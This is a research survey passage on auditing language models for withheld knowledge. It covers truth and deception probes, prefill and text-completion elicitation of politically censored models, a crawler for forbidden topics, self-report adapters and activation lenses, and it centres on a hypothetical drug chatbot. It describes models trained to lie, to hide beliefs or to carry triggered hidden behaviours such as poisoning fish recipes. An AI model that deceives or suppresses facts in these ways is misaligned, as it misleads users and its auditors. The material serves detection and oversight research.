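Logistic regression is a standard linear classifier, and "difference in means" is the method that produced the refusal direction, applied here to true and false cases. The bottom row is especially bad for CCS because its main attraction was that an auditor could train it on questions nobody can label, and doing that removed most of its value. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely switched to Bob's answers when it worked well in training.

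A different approach ignores what the model answers and flags cases where it produces the answer in an unusual way. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* recasts the vault problem this way, as distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. Mallen and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind from probe outputs at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behavior. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Some of this may come from detecting Bob's name, because the two best versions still scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on questions about capitals and authors, where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes.

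The results from quirky models are the best evidence that a truth probe can work on a model that outputs falsehoods, but the setup favours the probe. Half of the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question, so the models had to keep representing the truth. If fine-tuning never rewards a chatbot for giving the night-vision warning, the chatbot doesn't have to keep representing the fact behind it.

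### A perfect probe that reads the wrong thing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes the problem of the two reporters easier to measure by using a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Reward training produced a version of Gemma 2 9B that gave a false answer to every rival in the test.

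A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that training had scrambled the model's knowledge. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game calls for are identical, so the labels can't determine which of them a probe reads. With a rival, they are opposites, so any probe's scores for the two must add up to 1, and the first probe's 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for.

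The probe trained on both ally and rival examples had about twice as much training data as the ally-only probe, including labelled examples of deception, which an auditor usually lacks. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. But the failure of the ally-only probe fits the results from quirky models. In several versions of the game, that probe was perfect at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Testing a probe on additional honest examples may not catch the reversal, because for one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals.

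### Probes for deception

A deception probe detects whether a model is lying rather than whether a statement is true. Developers often train one by having a model produce the same statement twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive. One such probe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

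Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, also questioned whether the models that researchers use to test such probes hold the beliefs they are supposed to hide. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue, and it might instead have changed its belief or learned a reflex. They found little evidence of the hidden belief in most of the seven families of test models they examined. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers deny. Some are new versions of Cywiński and colleagues' gender model. One of these picks feminine endings when it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French. The new versions acted on the user's supposed gender more consistently in new situations than the earlier ones did.

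The detectors worked well on ordinary models prompted to lie but poorly on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When the base models of the 13 test models were prompted to lie, detectors that read activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. On the test models themselves, the median was between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison gives it an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief.

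In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of lie that most resembles a denied belief, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. These lies form one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies from four open models. On this part, the benchmark's standard deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916, so a probe can appear to detect lies by recognising their wording.

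*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) presents a promising method that has models play honest and deceptive characters, then restricts probes to the directions that distinguish those characters. These probes transferred better to new datasets than ordinary ones. Al Zami and colleagues got similarly good transfer on three of four models, using similar characters plus some who deny what they know. But they also ran a control using only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. In this control, the role-play directions did no better than random directions on Llama or Qwen, though one did better on Mistral.

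They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each one. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. For models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, it beat random directions by a few hundredths on Llama and failed on Mistral. An auditor could try this on the chatbot's denial about Dorvexin, but one positive reading would be weak evidence. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

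### The 78.3% in MechELK

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) reports much better results. According to the abstract, the method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive. The figure appears nowhere else in the paper. The paper also doesn't state how many cases there were, how the researchers chose them, or what counted as a success.

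Any such figure is hard to interpret because the method uses the correct answer to choose which features to add. It first uses sparse autoencoders to find features that are more active when a prompt ends with the correct answer than when it ends with a wrong one. It keeps the features that make the correct answer more likely when strengthened slightly, then adds them to the activations and records the model's new answer. Features chosen because they push a model towards "Paris" will often make it answer "Paris", whether or not it knew the answer.

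A simple control would be to give the method a wrong answer labeled as correct and see how often the model produces that wrong answer instead. Park and colleagues report no such test. They do report a false-positive rate of 12.7% in one model, but don't explain how they established which facts the model lacked. Their definition of latent knowledge doesn't help either, because it requires only that some linear function of the activations at some layer scores the correct answer above the others. With four candidate answers and 4,096 numbers per activation, such a function almost always exists for every answer, including the wrong ones.

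The paper also contains arithmetic errors. It gives average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the results in its main table average 83.4% and 74.0%. MechELK's lead over CCS is larger in the table than in the text, so the errors don't all favour the method. Still, the 78.3% isn't usable evidence of how often models have knowledge that they don't output.

### What a truth probe presupposes

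A supervised probe needs labels for what the model represents as true, but people can usually label only what they themselves take to be true. If the leaflet calls Dorvexin safe for drivers but the chatbot represents it as unsafe, labelling the leaflet's statement "true" trains the probe on a mistake. In their tests of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. But that filter removes the very facts that a model has stopped stating. Outside records can supply some of the missing labels, for instance on events that a model censors for political reasons, but they can't show that the model learned those facts.

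A linear probe also requires the model to represent truth along a direction, preferably the same one for arithmetic, history and drug safety. Burns and colleagues add that the model has to be evaluating whether the statement is true while processing it, which it may not do during an unrelated task. As with Basu and colleagues' hazard probe, a direction that separates true statements from false ones may have no effect on the model's answers.

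Finally, someone has to write the statements that the probe scores. An auditor who has never thought of night vision could run the probe on a list of 1,000 possible side effects, but the list would have to include night vision. This would take only 1,000 short prompts, and if the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the false statements, the auditor would get about ten false leads, few enough to check by hand.

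## Getting a model to say what it withholds, by prompting and by further training

A truth probe can only score statements that someone has written for it. An auditor can instead try to get the chatbot to write the night-vision warning itself by changing the circumstances in which it usually leaves the warning out.

### Why the context matters

Fine-tuning teaches a model what to write in the assistant's turn after prompts like those its developers collected. Suppose the chatbot lost its warning while training on short answers to patients. That training did not include the second half of a pharmacology chapter, or a reply that had already begun to list rare effects, so it probably had less influence on how the model continues those texts. Qi and colleagues' measurements support this for refusals, since their chat models differed from the base models mainly in the first few tokens of a reply.

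Training can also make a model omit information only when it writes as a particular character, such as the assistant. The model can predict what many other speakers would say, and it may predict that a pharmacist would mention night vision even though the assistant would not.

Several auditing techniques exploit this. The auditor can *prefill* the reply, which means writing its first words ("Less common effects of Dorvexin include") and letting the model continue. The auditor can also leave out the chat template and give the model a plain document to complete, such as the first half of a drug leaflet. A third technique is to have the model write as a different speaker, such as the user or a narrator commenting on the assistant's answer. Finally, the auditor can fill the context with questions and frank answers before asking the real question.

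Any of these techniques can also make the model invent an answer. A model that has to finish the sentence "Dorvexin can also impair" will write something, and night vision is a reasonable guess. The auditor should therefore use the same opening for several similar drugs that don't have this effect, and count how often the model names night vision for them.

### A study of censored models

Most tests of these techniques use models that researchers trained to keep a secret. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used models that Chinese companies had trained to censor political subjects. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, Qwen3 usually gives false answers but occasionally gives an accurate one, so it must have at least some of the facts.

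To build the test, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) and Tibet. Qwen3 32B answered every question five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their techniques and 90 for the test. Because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer close to 0, this selection favoured questions the model answers falsely over questions it refuses.

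They also needed a list of the facts a good answer would contain. GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answered each question 20 times. The researchers split its answers into single facts, then kept the ones that appeared at least three times and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct. This gave over 1,500 reference facts. For the question of why the Chinese authorities detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include that Liu helped draft the manifesto Charter 08 and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

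The main experiments used Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking, a smaller model that also handles images and always reasons before it answers. Each model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as stated if more of the ten replies gave it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

| Technique | 32B: facts stated | 32B: contradicted | 8B: facts stated | 8B: contradicted |
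| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or neutrality | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Prefilled reply | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Continuing the user's turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain text completion | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| 16 example answers | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
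| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

The text completion prompt imitated a written analysis of a censored chatbot. It showed the question and an evasive reply, then introduced the answer a more objective AI would give. With this prompt, both models stated many more of the facts. The completions still included some falsehoods, but often presented them as what a censored model would write.

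The researchers took the example questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and paired them with correct answers written by the model itself. Random chat exchanges also made the model's later answers noticeably more honest, which imitation of honest examples would not explain. Casademunt and colleagues think much of the gain comes from filling the context, perhaps because the censorship training has less effect in long conversations. The benefit in Qwen3 32B peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32.

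Continuing the user's turn made things worse. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. The larger one finished the user's sentence and then answered it, and the answer was almost always censored. This is evidence that, at least in this model, censorship training affects answers in the user's turn as well as the assistant's.

No technique removed all the falsehoods. With text completion, 17% of the 32B model's replies still contradicted at least one reference fact, down from 37% with ordinary questions. With honesty fine-tuning, 37% of the 8B model's replies did, down from 45%. An auditor without a list of reference facts would therefore have to sort true statements from false ones. Choosing the version that the replies give more often helps only if that version is usually true. Among the facts that the 8B model's replies either stated or contradicted, the true version was more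 common for about 38% before honesty fine-tuning and about 78% afterwards.

Casademunt and colleagues then tried the two strongest black-box methods on three much larger models:

| Model | Ordinary question | Text completion | 16 example answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

The share of facts that DeepSeek R1's replies contradicted fell from 24.8% to 2.0% with text completion and 3.6% with examples. Neither method needs access to weights or activations.

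Some of the gain may come from guesswork. The text completion prompt states that the official answer is misleading, so a model with no knowledge of a protest could still guess that the police used force. A stricter test would score only facts that such a model would be unlikely to guess, such as that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08.

### Recognising its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false replies. They left out replies of mixed accuracy and asked about the rest in two ways. One prompt presented the reply as another model's work, while the other was a follow-up question asking the model whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The table gives the balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

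| Judge | Qwen3 32B's replies | Qwen3 VL 8B's replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, told that another model wrote the reply | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked about its own last reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The 8B model distinguished its false replies from its truthful ones fairly well when the prompt attributed them to another model, but not when it was asked about them as its own. When asked about its own last reply, it admitted to errors in 20.5% of the false replies and 51.6% of the truthful ones. When the prompt attributed the same replies to another model, it flagged 95.5% of the false ones and 29.0% of the truthful ones.

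The model's rejection of its own false answers is evidence of suppression rather than ignorance, because a model that believed those answers would have no reason to reject them. But the answers also differ in tone, and a model could learn to distrust text that sounds like an official statement without knowing any of the facts. To rule this out, researchers could have the model judge short statements written in one neutral style, half of them true and half false.

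The probe results have a similar weakness. The researchers trained each probe in the usual way for deception probes, on 306 pairs of identical sentences that followed opposite instructions. They take the probe's success on censored replies as further evidence that the models represent the truth. But on the ten tuning questions, the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55, barely above chance, even though the researchers had used those questions to help choose the layer and the instructions. The test may have been easier because it left out the ambiguous replies.

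They also looked for the missing facts with sparse autoencoders, but most of the features they found only reflected the words already in the text.

### Finding topics that nobody has listed

The censored-models study began with topics that its researchers already knew to be sensitive. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to find such topics without a list. Their method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, repeats three steps:

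1. Prompt the model with a seed phrase, initially "a sensitive topic", and prefill its reply with the opening of a list of forbidden topics. Keep the first ten items that the model adds.
2. Discard any item that is too similar to an earlier one.
3. Have the model write six requests about each remaining item, then give it those requests in the ordinary way. If it refuses at least half of them, count the item as forbidden and use it as a possible seed for a later round.

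The last step matters because almost any model, whatever its training, would list forbidden topics after a prefilled opening that implies such a list exists. Testing each item without the prefilled words shows whether the model really refuses to discuss it.

Rager and colleagues first tested the crawler on Tülu 3 8B because its developers had published the safety training data, which covers 36 topics. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of the 36 according to the detailed results, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model for a list found 28 with fewer prompts. A model that openly refuses a topic may also name it when asked, in which case the crawler adds little.

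The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. It found that this model refused questions about Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and other subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Asking the model directly had not revealed this pattern.

In a sample of 300 replies from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals, the written reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. But it was also empty in many other replies, including short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Party's official positions. Only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals, compared with 50% of the whole sample, so empty reasoning is a poor way to identify refusals. It is also rarely enough to cause one. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

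When a censored model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning may include information that the answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 censored topics. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer. A keyword count is weak evidence of withheld facts, though, because reasoning is often longer than the answer and tends to repeat the question.

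Rager and colleagues used the crawler to compare two versions of R1 1776, a model that Perplexity had retrained to remove DeepSeek's censorship. Perplexity's own tests had found no political censorship. But an 8-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the 8-bit version, a problem that Perplexity had fixed by April 8, 2025. The retraining had apparently left enough of the censorship in the weights for small rounding errors to bring it back, so an auditor should test the exact version that people use.

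The crawler depends on writing the start of the model's reply, which most commercial services did not allow in 2025. It also detects only refusals, so it would miss the Dorvexin warning, which the chatbot leaves out without refusing anything. An auditor could adapt it by starting a reply with the opening of a list of rare side effects, letting the model complete the list, and checking which items never appear in ordinary replies. But side effects the model invented could also be missing from ordinary replies, so the auditor would still need to investigate each item.

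### Training a model to disclose

Honesty fine-tuning, which recovered the most facts from the 8B model, uses conversations in which the assistant has a reason to mislead. One system prompt, for example, tells the assistant to act as a car mechanic who plays down brake problems. In the version Casademunt and colleagues chose, the assistant gives a first reply, which may be deceptive, and the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased. The training rewards only the truthful answer to that question. None of the examples concern Chinese politics.

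The gain from honesty fine-tuning may not come entirely from learning to be honest. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, also made the models' answers to the tuning questions more truthful. Most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones from DeepSeek V3.2. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. Further training of almost any kind might also weaken the censorship. In the 32B model, honesty fine-tuning recovered fewer facts than text completion, so it isn't reliably the stronger method.

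Another way to train for disclosure is to train a model to describe its own behavior. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that models sometimes do this without extra training. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on examples of a behavior can describe that behavior even if none of the examples describe it. They called this behavioral self-awareness.

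Wang and colleagues later suggested that this happens because light fine-tuning can act like a constant steering vector, which affects the model on every prompt, including a question about itself. They also found that self-reports become much less reliable when the behavior appears only after a narrow trigger. If a model gives harmful advice only when a prompt mentions fish, a general question about its behavior may not activate what it learned about fish. Auditors need self-reports most in these cases, because ordinary testing is also likely to miss the trigger.

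One response is to train an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on many test models with known hidden behaviors. The auditor then attaches the adapter to a new model and asks the model about its behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, called a Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), using that model and its fine-tuning data.

Their method first finds a direction v for the hidden behavior. It is the average activation on the fine-tuning prompts minus the average on ordinary prompts. A second direction, s, separates text that describes a behavior in plain English from text that performs it. With h as the model's activation while it writes a self-report, the adapter learns to minimise

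L = L_text + L_behavior + 10 × L_style

L_behavior = average of max{0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)}

L_style = average of max{0, τ − cos(h, s)}

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. L_text is the usual next-token loss on 37 general self-reports, which never name the behavior. L_behavior keeps the direction v active while the model describes itself. L_style has a threshold τ for each layer and stops the model from performing the behavior, such as answering in French, when it should be describing it.

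Kutsyk and Zieliński tested SAR on eight versions of Qwen3 14B. Seven had a hidden behavior, such as switching to French after a rare marker or slipping poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target trait, which for the control was a harmless tendency towards thorough answers. SAR succeeded on an average of 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter scored 100% on a model that inserts French phrases but 0% on one that switches entirely to French, so its success on one behavior is weak evidence that it will succeed on a similar one.

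Counting the best of five answers overstates how useful both methods are, because an auditor who doesn't know the behavior can't pick out the right answer. Overall, 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's described a distinctive behavior that did not match the target. Independent raters who checked the labels found a smaller difference, with the introspection adapter producing 1.3 to 1.7 times as many such answers as SAR. An auditor can't rely on repetition to identify the true reports either, because at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers on the French-switching model confidently described the wrong behavior.

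SAR also needs the fine-tuning data. An auditor with that data could find the poisoned fish recipes by reading it, so the method is most useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples. One test model was trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions but gave false answers more generally. An automatic judge classed 420 of its 500 SAR reports as describing this broader tendency, and none of the introspection adapter's reports. Across the test models, the independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the judge had classed as broad, so the true count is probably much lower than 420.

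### How much access a model has to itself

A correct self-report doesn't have to come from introspection. SAR pushes the model's activations towards a direction researchers have extracted, and the model then writes about whatever that direction represents. The resulting text can be useful to an auditor even if the model has no access to its own state.

To test for such access, researchers inject a known concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Because they chose the concept, they can tell a correct report from an invented one. Lindsey (2026) introduced this method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and found that some models could sometimes notice and name the injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, the success rate was about 20%, with no false alarms when nothing had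 been injected. Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Part of the unreliability may come from how models answer rather than what they detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered that it had noticed nothing, but its intermediate layers contained a clear signal that it had detected the injection. This signal weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how AI introspection works, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. This resembles the suppressed beliefs that auditors look for, because the information is present and a better prompt elicits some of it.

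The reports still contained limited information about which of the nine concepts Kulveit had injected. The better prompt raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification would give.

A broader review, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026), is less favourable. Shiller repeated a year of such experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection. The review leaves open whether the best commercial models are different, since only the companies that own them can run the necessary experiments. Shiller argues that it is now up to those companies to show that they are.

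Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this standard. An auditor can apply it to the Dorvexin chatbot by showing the chatbot's replies to a second model and asking what they leave out. If the second model's answers are as good as the chatbot's own, the auditor gains nothing from the chatbot's self-report.

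Models also lack some basic information about themselves. In a quick experiment, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that leading models could usually identify their model family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Variengien suggests that models may learn about themselves largely from what people wrote about earlier models. If so, a chatbot asked what its training made it leave out may just repeat common criticisms of chatbots.

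### Revealing an answer or teaching one

Training a model to disclose what it withholds may only teach it what to say, and a model trained on thousands of confessions may make false ones. Training can also produce excellent results on a narrow test without giving the model general access to its own internal states. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and to name them with 84% accuracy. The training transferred only to a limited extent to related tasks, such as controlling a concept on request.

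The objection is weakest when the model discloses specific facts. Honesty fine-tuning on car repairs can't teach a model about Charter 77, so if the model mentions it afterwards, it had already learned about it. The training answers could also pass on another model's opinions, so their source needs checking. Casademunt and colleagues had the Qwen models rewrite some of the datasets and found that this generally worked better than using answers from Claude. Copying a Western model therefore can't explain the recovered facts.

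Reports about behavior need stronger controls, because a model could produce them by describing its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by applying SAR to five stages of one training run, which used the same data throughout. In the first two stages, the model had hardly learned to switch to French, and SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once the model had mostly learned the behavior, SAR succeeded on more than half. Replacing the behavior direction with a random one eliminated the correct reports. These results show that the reports depend on what the model has learned, although many are still wrong.

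MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* describes a related approach that trains models to explain the results of interpretability experiments on themselves. Researchers could hold back some of those experiments from training and check whether the model's explanations predict their results.

For the Dorvexin chatbot, an auditor could give the honesty training to two copies, one of which had never learned about the night-vision effect. If both then reported the effect equally often, the training would have taught them to report it. Few outside auditors have a copy that never learned about the effect, but they can still compare the trained chatbot's answers about night vision with its answers about hearing or taste. A chatbot that had only learned to report side effects would say yes to all of these questions.

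## Reading single concepts from a model's activations

An auditor can also look for the night-vision fact with a readout method, which turns the activation at a single token, such as the last token of "Dorvexin", into a short list of words or labelled features. The auditor can then search the list for anything unexpected. This doesn't require waiting for the chatbot to write the fact or listing statements for a probe to score.

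### The logit lens

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies an activation from an earlier layer by the same matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This can work because each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, so a middle layer's activation may already be in roughly the same form as the final one.

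Suppose a tiny model has two numbers per activation and a vocabulary of three words. A user asks it for a side effect of Dorvexin. The middle layer produces the activation (1, 2). The final layer adds (2, −3), which gives (3, −1).

| Word | Row of the output matrix | Score and probability, middle layer | Score and probability, final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| night | (0, 1) | 2 (70.5%) | −1 (0.5%) |
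| dryness | (1, 0) | 1 (25.9%) | 3 (26.8%) |
| drowsiness | (1, −1) | −1 (3.5%) | 4 (72.7%) |

The middle layer favours "night" and the final layer suppresses it. "Night" would appear in about one in 200 sampled replies, but the logit lens ranks it first on a single prompt.

The method fails when an earlier layer stores the same content in a different form. If that layer stored the two numbers in reverse order, as (2, 1), the output matrix would rank "dryness" first and the auditor would miss "night". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as useful but often brittle, and introduces the tuned lens, which adds a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. This is the wrong target for finding suppressed ideas, because a correction that predicts the final output well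 will learn to list "drowsiness".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of concepts instead of borrowing the model's vocabulary. It is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations. It turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction vᵢ for each active feature:

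f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W, b, c and the directions. In the basic version, it minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions all have length one because the network could otherwise lower the second penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

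The strongest features are often dull ones that are active on almost any text. A score borrowed from search engines favours features that are active here but rare elsewhere:

score = fᵢ × log(1/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which feature i is active. Suppose a feature for formal prose has strength 8 and is active on one token in 10, while a feature for impaired vision has strength 3 and is active on one in 10,000. With natural logarithms, formal prose scores 18.4 and impaired vision scores 27.6.

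A feature for allergy drugs is also rare, so it would score well on any question about Dorvexin without giving the auditor new information. Casademunt and colleagues had the same problem with their censored models. One remedy is to discard features that are just as active for a similar drug that lacks the side effect.

Features also come without names, so researchers or another language model label each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. These labels can be wrong. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) still describe reliable labelling as difficult and propose examining both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes.

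### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that corrects for the change of form between layers without training it to predict the output. The team, at Anthropic, asked how a slight change to an activation h would affect the final activation, at the same token and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They averaged it over tokens and over 1,000 short texts:

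J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

W_U is the output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity. The list contains words that the activation tends to make the model write at some point, not necessarily next.

In the toy model, J for the earlier layer swaps the two numbers back, so (2, 1) becomes (1, 2) and "night" comes first again. The final layer adds (2, −3), which doesn't appear in J because adding a constant doesn't alter the effect of a small change. If training had instead taught the final layer to erase the second number in every context, J would erase it too, and "night" would come last. The lens is therefore better at finding an idea that the model suppresses in some conversations than one it suppresses everywhere. In practice, Gurnee and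 colleagues usually stop the calculation one layer before the end, so suppression that happens only in the last layer would not affect the readout.

On six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the Jacobian lens revealed the step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive layers. The logit lens listed "Mars" only in later layers, and the tuned lens listed "red" almost from the start.

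The lens works on a feature's direction as well as on an activation. For one sparse autoencoder feature, it produced "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages on which the feature was most active turned out to include hoax and April Fools' papers. Because those passages were about neutron capture, the Hubble constant and a conference in Tallinn, "technical prose" would otherwise have been a natural label for the feature.

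### Does the model use what the lens lists?

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The lens's definition nearly guarantees this result, since the lens selects directions that affect what the model writes.

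Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a better test. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout even though it is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, and that the swaps don't work just because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

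The lens covers only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of typical concepts into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

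The remainder still affects behavior. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, yet numbers appeared in the readout only when a question required the count. A model can therefore rely on information that the lens doesn't list, and a chatbot that has learned to steer drivers away from Dorvexin as a matter of routine might do so without "night" appearing in the readout.

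### Ideas that the prompt puts there

Gurnee and colleagues also told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the readout at several layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept less prominent but did not remove it.

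Merely mentioning a concept, with no instruction about it, put it in the readout on most trials. If the auditor asks whether Dorvexin affects night vision, "night" in the readout is almost worthless as evidence, so the question has to leave out the suspected effect.

### Omissions and hidden aims

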